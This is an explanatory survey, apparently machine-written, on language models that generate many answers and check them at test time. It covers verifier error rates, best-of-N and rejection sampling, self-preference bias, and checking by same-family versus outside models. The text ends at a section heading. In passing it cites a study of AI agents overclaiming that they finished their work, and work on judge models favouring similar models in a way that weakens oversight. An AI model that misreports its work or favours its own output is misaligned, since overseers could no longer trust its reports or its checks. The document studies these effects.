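# Using one language model to both generate and check answers at test time: bias, self-preference and generalisation

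## Sampling many answers and letting one model choose

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a program draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. Developers use this variation by letting the model attempt a hard problem many times and then keeping one of the attempts. This is a form of *test-time scaling*, which means using more computation when a model answers a question rather than when it is trained. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models*, attribute the success of repeated sampling to coverage, the chance that at least one attempt is right, and to the quality of the selection that follows. Coverage is easy to increase by drawing more samples,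 but selection is harder because it requires recognising the right answer among the wrong ones. In many systems, the model that wrote the answers also selects among them.

### One problem, two hundred attempts

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong high-school students. Every answer is an integer from 0 to 999, so a program can grade it by comparing numbers. Problem 11 of the second 2024 exam asks for the number of triples of nonnegative integers (a, b, c) that satisfy both

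a + b + c = 300 and a²b + a²c + b²a + b²c + c²a + c²b = 6,000,000.

The answer is 601. The two conditions imply that (100 − a)(100 − b)(100 − c) = 0, so at least one of the numbers is 100. The other two must add up to 200, which gives 201 possible pairs, and the 100 can be in any of three positions. That makes 603 triples, but (100, 100, 100) is counted three times, so we subtract 2.

Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, gave this problem 200 times to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. Only one of the 200 solutions gave 601 as the final answer, while 124 gave 1, which is what a solver gets by finding (100, 100, 100) and stopping.

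In this first stage the model is the *generator* (some papers say "solver"). Each solution contains a *chain of thought*, the written-out reasoning that precedes the final answer. The solutions differ more at a higher *sampling temperature*, which makes less probable tokens more likely to be chosen. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token, so repeated runs are nearly identical. Zhao and colleagues used a high temperature of 1.5 because 200 near-copies of one wrong solution would have been useless.

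In the second stage, the same model acted as the *verifier*, which judges whether a candidate answer is correct. It received a fresh prompt with the problem, one candidate solution, and instructions to rewrite the solution as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, check it for errors, and finish with a verdict of correct or incorrect. Using one model to both generate and check answers is called *self-verification*. Zhao and colleagues repeated the check 50 times for each candidate and averaged the verdicts. The only solution ending in 601 scored 98%. The best-scoring wrong answer, 6, reached 76%, and the answer 1 scored at most 36%.

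The last stage returns the candidate with the highest score, here 601. This rule is called *best-of-N*, where N is the number of candidates. A *majority vote*, also known as self-consistency, skips the second stage and returns the most frequent final answer, which is 1 on this problem. More samples would probably not change that result, because they only make the vote more likely to return the model's most probable answer.

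*Rejection sampling* is a third way to select, in which the generator produces one solution at a time until the verifier accepts one. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, limited it to ten attempts and kept the tenth if the verifier had accepted none. Rejection sampling needs only a yes or no from the verifier, whereas best-of-N needs a score, and it can stop after one sample on easy problems.

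Two measures describe the generator before any selection. *Pass@1* is the chance that one sampled answer is correct, and *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Zhao and colleagues' results for Gemini 1.5 Pro show how much the two can differ and where the selection rules fall between them.

| Gemini 1.5 Pro, problems solved | AIME 2024, second exam (of 15) | MATH benchmark (of 500) |
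|---|---|---|
| One sample (pass@1) | 1 | 426 |
| Majority vote over 200 samples | 4 | 460 |
| Self-verification over 200 samples | 8 | 467 |
| At least one of 200 samples correct (pass@200) | 11 | 495 |

The score of eight out of 15 was one higher than the published score of o1-preview, an OpenAI model from the same period trained specifically for long reasoning. These are single runs, and with 15 problems a difference of one or two means little. On the larger MATH set, self-verification beat majority voting, which needs no extra model calls, by only seven problems. Gemini 1.5 Pro is also far behind the models of late 2026, so the table is best read as an illustration of how the method works.

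The bottom row is an upper limit that only a judge that never errs could reach. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) points out that pass@k is usable in practice only where a program can test each answer, as when a coding task comes with its own tests. Other tasks need a selection rule that can make mistakes. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports that every selection rule it tested on AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) fell short of pass@k.

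Checking is also expensive. Each verdict on an AIME solution took about 13,000 output tokens, so 50 verdicts on each of 200 solutions take about 130 million. Zhao and colleagues estimated the cost at about $650 per question at the prices of the time. Dropping weak candidates after ten checks would reduce it to about $200, and using the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash for the checks would reduce it to $12.

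A *base model* has learned only to predict the next token in a very large body of text, while a *post-trained model* has had further training, for example to follow instructions or to reason at length before answering. Lu and colleagues compared the two kinds across 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Base versions of Llama 3 did badly as generators, partly because the question-and-answer format was unfamiliar to them. Post-training raised problem-solving accuracy by 35.4% on average for the Qwen3 models and by 8.2% for the older Qwen2.5 models. Most self-verification pipelines use post-trained models, but getting better at solving problems does not necessarily make a model better at judging its own solutions.

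### Why developers give one model both jobs

The first reason is convenience. Self-verification needs only a second prompt, while a purpose-built verifier needs training data, usually thousands of solutions labelled right or wrong, and takes up room on the servers next to the generator. However, *Trust but Verify!* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025), which lists 42 approaches to building a verifier, from hand-written rules to models trained with reinforcement learning, reports that a model given only a prompt often judges reasoning worse than one trained for the task. Researchers therefore continue to develop dedicated verifiers. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) describes one that reads all the candidates together, whereas earlier designs scored each separately.

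Self-verification also works without an answer key or a test program. Most new questions come with neither, and this is the normal situation for agents that search the web. *FineVerify* (2026), a method for such agents, uses the same model to find and verify answers. Even the much simpler method of keeping the answer in which the model reported the most confidence helped a little there. With four attempts per question, Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.5% overall this way, compared with 73.1% by majority vote. An outside judge is not always better. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, GPT-5 generally judged other models' work less well than those models did themselves, and it sometimes marked correct attempts as wrong.

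The belief that checking is easier than solving comes from the theory of computation, which has a large class of problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to confirm. In graph colouring, for example, the task is to give each point in a network one of a few colours so that no two connected points match. Finding a colouring can take a long search, but checking one takes a single pass over the connections.

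The AIME problem only partly fits this picture. To refute the answer 1, a verifier needs to find just one other triple that works, such as (100, 0, 200). Its nonzero terms are 100² × 200 and 200² × 100, which add up to 6,000,000. To confirm 601, the verifier must check that no triple is missing or counted twice, which is close to solving the problem again. A model that could not do this as a generator has no obvious advantage as a verifier, except that it now has a written argument to examine.

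### The early dispute, 2021 to 2024

The method began with separate models for generating and checking answers. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that the best models of the time still often got wrong. They trained a version of GPT-3 as the generator, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct. They then trained a second model, the verifier, on these labels to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. For each new problem, the verifier ranked 100 sampled solutions and the system returned the top one. A 6-billion-parameter generator with a verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter generator that answered once. Cobbe and colleagues took verification to be "a simpler task than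 generation in general". They kept the two models separate so that the generator would not overfit its training problems, but thought that combining them should be possible in principle. Accuracy rose up to about 400 samples per problem and then declined, which they attributed to larger samples containing more wrong solutions that the verifier wrongly rated highly.

From 2023, several groups tested whether a model could judge answers without labels or special training, and the results were mostly discouraging. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had GPT-4 review and revise its answers to GSM8K problems. Accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. They found that earlier reports of success had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024),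 in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, let GPT-4 propose a solution, judge it and try again, for up to 15 rounds. On Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks, the share of solved problems rose from 40% to 55%. On graph colouring it dropped from 16% to 2%, because GPT-4 rejected 113 of the 118 correct colourings it saw. When a short program checked the colourings instead, 15 independent samples from GPT-4 were enough to solve 40%. Stechly and colleagues concluded that the argument from the theory of computation has little bearing on language models, which may be retrieving something similar from their training text rather than checking anything. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, came closest to the pipeline described above by asking each model to pick the best of several of its own answers. In 54 of 56 tests, across four kinds of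 task, the pick was not reliably better than a random one. The strongest models tended to do slightly better than random. GPT-4 Turbo, for instance, scored 94.3% against 93.6% on GSM8K. Jiang and colleagues did not claim that a model can never judge better than it generates.

These experiments are weaker evidence against self-verification than their titles suggest. Huang and colleagues tested revision, in which a model can replace a right answer with a wrong one. A pipeline that only selects among candidates doesn't change them. Jiang and colleagues asked the model to choose one answer from a list, while Zhao and colleagues ran 50 long checks on each candidate. That difference in effort may explain much of the difference in results, though the models also differed.

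The wording of the check matters too. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, returned to Blocksworld with a prompt that listed the conditions for each move and instructed the model to check its plan move by move. After repeated rounds of critique and revision, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose from 49.8% to 89.3% with no outside checker. The smaller Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, did not improve on this puzzle. Bohnet and colleagues point out that planning puzzles may be a favourable case, because their rules define exactly what to check. Word problems have no such rules, but models can sometimes correct their reasoning there too. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in the middle of chains of thought on mathematical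 problems and found that a range of open-weight models often corrected them as they continued writing.

Language models are still not dependable judges. Zhao and colleagues collected difficult cases left over from their own experiments and asked other models to judge them. GPT-4o recognised 31% of the wrong solutions as wrong, and o1-preview 68.8%. A verifier can evidently pick one right solution out of 200 and still accept many wrong ones. Asking whether models can check themselves is therefore less useful than asking which answers a model selects when it judges its own work, and why it errs. It may favour its own writing, or repeat while checking the mistake it made while solving. A further question is whether a method tuned on contest mathematics also works on harder problems and other kinds of task.

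## How a checker's mistakes decide which answers survive

A verifier can err by rejecting a correct answer or by accepting a wrong one. The *true acceptance rate*, *a*, is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts. The *false acceptance rate*, *b*, is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. These two rates and the generator's accuracy, *p*, determine how often an accepted answer is right.

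### Two error rates on one problem

Suppose the generator keeps answering the same problem and the verifier judges each answer separately. The chance that a sampled answer is correct and passes is pa. The chance that it is wrong and passes is (1 − p)b. Rejected answers drop out, so the share of correct answers among those that remain is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

A checker's *precision* is the share of the answers it passes that are correct. Rejection sampling returns the first answer that passes, so its accuracy on a problem equals the checker's precision on that problem, as Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *ROC-n-reroll*.

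Suppose a generator is right half the time (p = 0.5), and a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers (a = 0.9) and 60% of wrong ones (b = 0.6). Out of 100 samples, the verifier keeps 45 of the 50 correct answers and 30 of the 50 wrong ones, so precision is 45/75 = 0.60. Lowering b to 0.3 cuts the wrong answers kept to 15 and raises precision to 45/60 = 0.75. Raising a would help much less here. Even if the verifier accepted every correct answer, precision would reach only 50/80 = 0.625 with b still at 0.6.

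When a = b, the formula reduces to p. A verifier that accepts right and wrong answers equally often therefore adds nothing, however strict it is. Subtracting p from the formula gives the improvement on one problem:

p(1 − p)(a − b) / (pa + (1 − p)b).

The improvement is zero if the generator always or never solves the problem, and negative if the verifier is more likely to accept a wrong answer than a right one. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) derive an equivalent result in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, where the difference a − b (Youden's index) determines how much rejection sampling gains.

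Precision depends on the ratio of a to b, but the number of samples that rejection sampling needs depends on their size. The average is 1/(pa + (1 − p)b), which is about 1.7 in the example with b = 0.3. A stricter verifier with a = 0.45 and b = 0.15 would give the same precision of 0.75 but need 3.3 samples.

A strict verifier does more harm when the number of attempts is limited. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, counts a problem as failed if the verifier accepts none of N attempts. The success rate is then precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) multiplied by the chance that the verifier accepts at least one attempt. With a single attempt, this is the chance that the answer is both correct and accepted. That is lower than the success rate without a verifier, unless the verifier accepts every correct answer. Iyengar found this loss in data from a 32-billion-parameter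 coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. With one attempt per issue, a language-model verifier reduced the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1% because it rejected correct patches.

### A ceiling that more sampling cannot raise

With more attempts, it becomes almost certain that at least one answer will pass, and the success rate approaches precision. It cannot exceed precision, because drawing more answers does not change a, b or p. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used this argument against the hope that a weak model could match a strong one just by trying more often.

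Stroebl and colleagues used unit tests as verifiers, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks, come with a few tests per task, and the extended versions HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add many more. Stroebl and colleagues accepted programs that passed the original tests, then used the extended tests to check whether those programs were correct. They drew at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+, from models that included GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Cohere's Command series. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. In many cases they were correct less often than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, so even unlimited sampling would not have raised the weaker model to GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy.

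The selection formula explains part of this result. Suppose the tests pass every correct program and 10% of wrong ones. A generator with p = 0.9 then reaches a precision of 0.99, but one with p = 0.3 reaches only 0.81, because it produces many more wrong programs, so more of them pass.

The false acceptance rate depends on the generator and is higher for stronger models. When Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval, 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, passed the original tests, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's. A strong model's wrong programs are presumably closer to being right. This is consistent with the results of Stroebl and colleagues, who measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong. If we assume accuracies of 10% and 90% for illustration, these rates mean that about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of the strong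 one's.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked when it is best to stop sampling. They gave a model one point for returning a correct program, subtracted a penalty for a wrong one, and gave nothing if no program passed. With a penalty of four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they tested, even though extra attempts carried no penalty. Easy tasks usually produce a passing program within a few attempts, so later attempts go to hard tasks, where p is low and a passing program is more likely to be wrong.

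Best-of-N accuracy also has a ceiling, even though the method has no acceptance threshold. As the number of candidates grows, the selected answer comes from the very top of the verifier's scores, so accuracy approaches the share of answers there that are correct. Dorner and colleagues prove that this ceiling cannot be predicted from results with few samples. In their experiments on GSM8K, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B verified Qwen3-1.7B's answers equally well with few samples, but their performance diverged as the number of samples grew.

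Ranking answers can work better or worse than accepting or rejecting each one. Iyengar compared the two methods on published answers by Llama 3.1 70B, ranking them with Weaver, a score that combines many weak verifiers. On MATH-500, which contains 500 competition problems, the top-ranked answer was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for accept-or-reject verdicts by language models. On GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, the top-ranked answer was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for a single accept-or-reject verdict per answer.

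### Why pooling problems overstates the benefit

Lu and colleagues turned the selection formula into a measure for whole benchmarks. Their *verifier gain* is the verifier's precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) minus the generator's accuracy without a verifier. It needs only one round of answers and verdicts, so it is practical for comparing hundreds of pairs of models. However, they calculated precision from acceptance rates pooled across the whole benchmark, which can make the benefit look larger than it is.

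An example with two problems shows why. Both have a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, but the generator solves the first 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. The table shows what happens to 100 sampled answers per problem.

| | Easy problem (p = 0.9) | Hard problem (p = 0.1) | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that pass | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Wrong answers that pass | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Precision | 0.942 | 0.167 | 0.643 |

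Pooled precision is 90/140 = 0.643, which is 14 percentage points above the generator's average accuracy of 0.50. But someone who asks both questions gets one answer to each, so accuracy after resampling is the average of 0.942 and 0.167. That is 0.554, a gain of only about 5 points. The pooled figure overstates the gain because the easy problem supplies 86 of the 140 accepted answers.

If a and b are the same on every problem and a is larger than b, pooling overstates the gain whenever problems differ in difficulty. This happens because easier problems have both higher precision and more accepted answers. If a or b varies between problems, pooling can overstate or understate the gain.

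Lu and colleagues tested their measure against resampling, pairing 12 post-trained models in all 144 combinations. Pairs with a higher verifier gain improved more with resampling, and the correlation was stronger with ten attempts per problem than with three. This is good evidence that the measure can rank pairs of models, but weaker evidence about the size of the benefit, because a measure that exaggerated every gain by the same proportion would correlate just as well.

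Iyengar measured a related pooling error on GPQA. Replacing a single check with a majority vote over nine raised the success rate by 1.2 points with 4 candidates per question, 3.3 points with 16 and 4.8 points with 64. A forecast from pooled acceptance rates predicted gains of 3.7, 7.3 and 10.0 points, while one that used each question's own rates predicted 1.2, 3.3 and 4.6. The pooled forecast was too high because both acceptance rates varied with the difficulty of the question.

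### The generation-verification gap

An earlier measure avoids this problem by its definition. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the *generation-verification gap* between a generator f and a verifier g as

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(g)]) − J(f).

Here J is accuracy averaged over problems, and f[w(g)] represents the generator's answers to each problem after weighting them by the verifier's scores. If the verifier only accepts or rejects, accepted answers get weight 1 and rejected answers get weight 0, and the first term is the selection formula averaged over problems. For the two problems in the table, the gap would be 0.054.

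Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each problem by the improvement still possible. Going from 0.50 to 0.60 and from 0.90 to 0.92 both give a relative gap of 0.2. This makes generators of different strength easier to compare, because a generator already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point.

They measured the gap for base models of the Qwen, Llama and Yi series, mostly with each model judging its own answers. Every model wrote 128 answers per problem and judged each one once. In one version, the score was the probability the model assigned to the word "Correct". In another, the model reasoned in writing before giving a verdict or a score from 1 to 10. The second version was more reliable.

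On GSM8K and the harder MATH benchmark, very small or old models such as Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 2 7B gained nothing from almost every version of the check, although they could solve some of the problems. When the models reasoned before scoring, the relative gap increased steadily with training compute, but the absolute gap showed no such trend. When Song and colleagues paired different models as generator and verifier, the gap was larger with stronger verifiers and smaller with stronger generators, which fits the finding that a strong model's mistakes are harder to detect.

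The type of task also mattered. On the factual questions in Natural Questions, the gap stayed below one point for every Qwen2 model, although the 72-billion-parameter version answered 41% correctly. A model that does not know a fact has little to check an answer against. On 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter model raised its accuracy from 8.8% to about 26%, but versions with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained almost nothing. Checking a Sudoku grid is much easier than filling one in, but the smaller models apparently could not even check one.

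These results come from base models released in 2023 and 2024. Song and colleagues repeated some of the experiments with models trained to follow instructions and got noisier results. New measurements are therefore needed to establish whether the trend with training computation holds for current reasoning models.

### Mistakes that repeated checks remove, and mistakes that they keep

A developer who finds b too high might run the check several times and take a majority vote. Whether this helps depends on how the checker's mistakes are distributed over the wrong answers.

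Suppose 40% of wrong answers contain an error the verifier never detects, so they pass every check. The other 60% pass one check in five, by chance. A single check then accepts 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 52% of wrong answers. A majority vote over nine checks almost eliminates the chance mistakes and reduces b, the share of wrong answers accepted, to 41%. Neither more votes nor a unanimity rule can bring b below 40%, because the persistent errors pass every time. If half of all answers are correct (p = 0.5) and each correct answer has a 90% chance of passing a check, precision rises from 0.63 with one check to 0.71 with nine, where it stays with further checks.

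Voting can also lower precision. A wrong answer that passes three checks in four will pass a majority vote over nine checks 95% of the time. Voting can raise the pass rate of correct answers in the same way, and Iyengar proves that extra votes lower precision on a problem exactly when they multiply b by a larger factor than a.

Iyengar's data show both outcomes. Llama 3.1 70B again produced the answers, and each check used a judge chosen at random from a group of eight language models. On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Using nine checks instead of one raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones, and the success rate hardly changed. On GPQA, nine checks cut the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter and slightly raised it for correct ones, which produced the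 gains described above.

Different judges can make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. At that correlation, the ten provide only about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

Repeated verdicts from one model may add even less. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether AI agents had admitted leaving work incomplete, reviewing each of 774 cases eight times. All eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. These figures measure consistency rather than accuracy, and the task was not mathematics. But a judge this consistent will repeat most of its mistakes, so a majority vote can correct few of them.

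Changing the form of the check may help more than repeating it. Song and colleagues found that scores from different versions of the check were weakly correlated. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, three versions gave gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points when used alone, and keeping only the answers that passed all three gave a gap of 3.7 points. Some of that gain may simply come from stricter filtering.

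Repeating the checks also makes scores more fine-grained. In the AIME example, a majority vote over the 50 checks would have accepted both the correct answer and the best wrong one, but ranking answers by their average score separated them. An answer with an error that the verifier never detects would still score 100%, so ranking does not remove the problem of persistent mistakes.

### When a bonus for one's own text cancels out

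The argument so far doesn't depend on who wrote the answers. Now suppose that a model adds a fixed bonus to the score of any text it wrote itself, a simple form of *self-preference*. The effect of this bonus on self-verification depends on how the system uses the scores.

Suppose a model writes three answers that deserve 8, 6 and 5 points out of 10, then adds a bonus of 2 points to each when it judges them. The scores become 10, 8 and 7, and best-of-N still returns the first answer. A constant bonus doesn't change which answer is chosen when all the candidates come from the judging model, because adding the same amount to every score leaves their order unchanged.

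The result is different if the system accepts any answer with at least 7 points. Only the first answer would pass without the bonus, but all three pass with it. Rejection sampling might then stop at the answer that deserves 5, and an agent that revises its work until the score is high enough would stop too early. The bonus also matters when answers from several models compete. Another model's answer that deserves 7 and gets no bonus loses to the judge's own answer, which deserves 6 but receives 8.

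Dorner and colleagues provide the general argument. As a developer moves the acceptance threshold from strict to lenient, both a and b rise, and plotting a against b gives the verifier's *ROC curve* for that problem. The accuracy of best-of-N depends only on p, the number of samples and this curve. For the better of two answers, for example, the gain over a single answer is

p(1 − p)(2H − 1),

where H is the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one. A constant bonus changes neither H nor the curve. For rejection sampling with a fixed threshold, however, the bonus moves the verifier to a more lenient point on the curve, with a higher b.

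In principle, a developer can undo such a shift by adjusting the threshold. Iyengar found a comparable case with 19 reward models, which are trained to score answers. At a fixed threshold, 16 of them accepted wrong answers from Llama 3.1 70B more often than those from the smaller 8B version. When the threshold was adjusted to accept 90% of each generator's correct answers, only 9 did so, which is what chance would produce. The shift came from the generator's strength rather than from authorship, but the same correction would work for a constant bonus.

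That correction requires some answers labelled correct or incorrect, and developers often use self-verification because they have no labels. A prompt that asks only whether an answer is correct is harder to adjust, because the threshold depends on the model's own standard of correctness. Sampling the verdict many times and ranking answers by their average, as Zhao and colleagues did, avoids choosing a threshold.

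Even in a ranking, the bonus cancels exactly only if the scale has room for it. On a scale that ends at 10, answers that deserve 9 and 10 both receive 10 after a one-point bonus, so the verifier can no longer separate them. This can matter in practice. When Song and colleagues asked models to score their own answers from 1 to 10, every model gave 10 most often.

Ranking the candidates protects against the bonus only if the bonus is also the same for right and wrong answers. A model that misreads a problem while solving it may misread it the same way while checking, and then it raises the scores of only the wrong answers that contain the misreading. This changes the order of the candidates. It would show up as *own-error acceptance*, a tendency to accept one's own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers.

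## Checking by the same model, a related model or an unrelated one

If a model tends to repeat its own mistakes when it checks its answers, a different model might catch them. But one of the two models is usually better at the task, and a better verifier would catch more mistakes no matter which model wrote the answer. Much of the evidence for outside verifiers doesn't separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a better one.

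### Twenty-one models checking one another

Lu and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with 37 open models from seven families. A family is a series that a developer releases in several sizes, such as Qwen3 with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They counted the base and post-trained versions of a series as separate families. In the main experiment, 21 post-trained models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families solved problems from nine benchmarks, then judged their own answers and each other's. The benchmarks cover mathematics (GSM8K and 963 AIME problems), logic and calculation (Sudoku, matrix multiplication and a logic puzzle called 3SAT), and knowledge (GPQA, CommonsenseQA and two parts of MMLU, a collection of exam questions).

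Lu and colleagues averaged each verifier's results separately over its own answers (self-verification), answers by other models in its family (same-family verification) and answers by models from other families (cross-family verification). Self-verification produced the smallest verifier gain and cross-family verification the largest. Models that solved more problems did not gain more from checking their own answers. Compared with models that solved fewer, they accepted more of their own wrong answers and those of other models in their family, but slightly fewer wrong answers from other families.

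The contrast was sharpest for Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the strongest families, which gained almost nothing from self-verification. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 gained somewhat more, which is consistent with what Song and colleagues had found for older models. Lu and colleagues conclude that verifiers are biased towards solutions that resemble their own reasoning, and they advise against using strong reasoning models to check themselves.

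The family names make some models look less related than they are. The four DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its much larger R1 model. A Qwen2.5 model that checks one of them therefore counts as a cross-family verifier, although the two have a common ancestor.

### A strong model's mistakes are harder to catch

A simpler possible explanation for these averages is that strong models make mistakes that any verifier would struggle to spot. In self-verification, a stronger verifier always checks a stronger generator, because they are the same model. In cross-family verification, all the verifiers check a similar mix of generators, and the strongest ones have a slightly easier mix because it excludes their own family. False acceptance would then rise with solving ability in self-verification but not in cross-family verification, even if no model favoured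 its own reasoning.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found that strong models make mistakes that other models often miss. They had GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters judge one another's answers to about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about text. To compare generators fairly, they measured false acceptance only on problems that every generator sometimes got wrong. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B, which had written neither set of answers, rejected 68% of the wrong answers by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 come from the same developer, which might explain part of the difference. But nearly every verifier, including GPT-4o, caught a smaller share of mistakes as the generator got stronger.

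The verifier gain can differ greatly between two generators even when the verifier has no bias towards either. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct answers. If it checks a generator that is right half the time and accepts 32% of its wrong answers, the share of correct answers among those it accepts is 75%, a gain of 25 points. If it checks a generator that is right 80% of the time and accepts 83% of its wrong answers, the share is 82%, a gain of only 2 points.

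Zhou and colleagues also looked for the reason by having GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic calculation errors and missing final answers. It found fewer of these in stronger models' answers. A strong model's wrong answer is more often coherent. For example, it may miss a case early on but be consistent from there. Iyengar found the same pattern with unit tests, which have no reasoning style to favour.

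Errors in the answer key may exaggerate the trend on GSM8K. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, excluded six of their 198 selected GSM8K problems because the published answer was wrong or the problem did not determine an answer. If about 3% of all GSM8K problems have this defect, they could account for a large part of the answers marked wrong for a model that scores 95%. A verifier may be right to accept such an answer, but the benchmark counts this as a false acceptance.

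None of this rules out that models are biased towards their own reasoning. To isolate such a bias, several models would have to judge the same wrong answers, including their own, but Lu and colleagues compare average verdicts on different sets of wrong answers.

### Similarity between generator and verifier

Lu and colleagues tested their interpretation more directly by measuring how similar the models' solutions were. They used the three smallest models from each of the four post-trained families, all with at most 14 billion parameters. An embedding model turned each solution into a list of numbers that reflects its content. The similarity of two models was the average cosine between their lists for the same problems, which is higher when the texts are more alike. Each of the 12 generators had two verifiers from its own family and nine from other families, giving 24 same-family pairs and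 108 cross-family pairs.

In both same-family and cross-family pairs, verifiers accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions were more like their own. The verifier gain fell as similarity increased in the cross-family pairs, but gains in the same-family pairs were too small to show a clear trend.

Lu and colleagues left self-verification out of this analysis because it provides only one data point per model. The result therefore supports their explanation of poor self-verification only if the trend continues from similar models to identical ones. Generator strength could also explain the trend. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models both tend to reconsider their steps as they write, so their solutions may look alike. They are also the strongest generators, whose mistakes are hardest to catch.

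A second similarity measure partly addresses this problem. Lu and colleagues calculated the probability each verifier assigned to each generator's text, then subtracted that generator's average across all verifiers. This mostly compares different verifiers of the same generator, so the generator's strength can explain little of the result. False acceptance still rose with similarity in both groups, and the cross-family gain still fell. The same-family gain rose very slightly, contrary to the general claim. The adjustment also did not correct for differences between verifiers, so a lenient verifier that assigns high probability to every generator's text would produce the same pattern without preferring similar reasoning.

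*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) independently found that every judge it tested gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. It measured similarity by how often two models respond alike, beyond the agreement expected from their accuracy. The relationship remained after controlling for the judged model's accuracy, and was stronger for judges with fewer than 32 billion parameters. Similarity therefore seems to affect scores in addition to accuracy, although the judges were scoring other models, not themselves.

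### Reasoning models may already have checked

Lu and colleagues also compared the base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. In both series, post-training made the models less likely to reject correct answers but more likely to accept their own wrong answers. The gain from self-verification fell, as did Qwen3's gain from same-family verification. Gains from cross-family verification rose in both series, especially for Qwen3.

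This comparison has the same weakness as the main one. Post-training changes both the generator and the verifier in self-verification, but only the verifier in cross-family verification, and a more accurate generator leaves less room for verification to improve the results. The cross-family group also included base models, so a post-trained Qwen3 model that checked a base Qwen3 model counted as an outside verifier. Some of the rise in cross-family gains may come from checking weak base models.

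Lu and colleagues propose another explanation that does not involve bias. A reasoning model often checks its work while solving, so a separate check by the same model may catch few additional errors. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait", "let me check" and "that's wrong". At least one such phrase appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

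Accidental matches, such as a word problem about someone waiting for a bus, probably explain very little of this difference, because they would also have appeared in the Llama 3 outputs. But a phrase like "wait" shows only that the model reconsidered a step, not that it found an error. The two families that check often are also the two strongest, so a separate check could help them less either because they have already checked their work or because their mistakes are harder to catch. A direct test would be to stop a model from checking while it solves a problem and measure whether a separate check then helps more.

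If the explanation is right, the wrong answers that remain have already passed one check by the same model and are likely to pass another. The model would accept many of its own mistakes even if it did not favour its own style, and a verifier with different weaknesses could catch some of them.

The experiment may also have missed some of the hardest cases, because Lu and colleagues limited every output to 8,192 tokens and discarded those without a final answer or verdict. Models that reason at length are most likely to reach that limit on difficult problems.

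### Which tasks gain most

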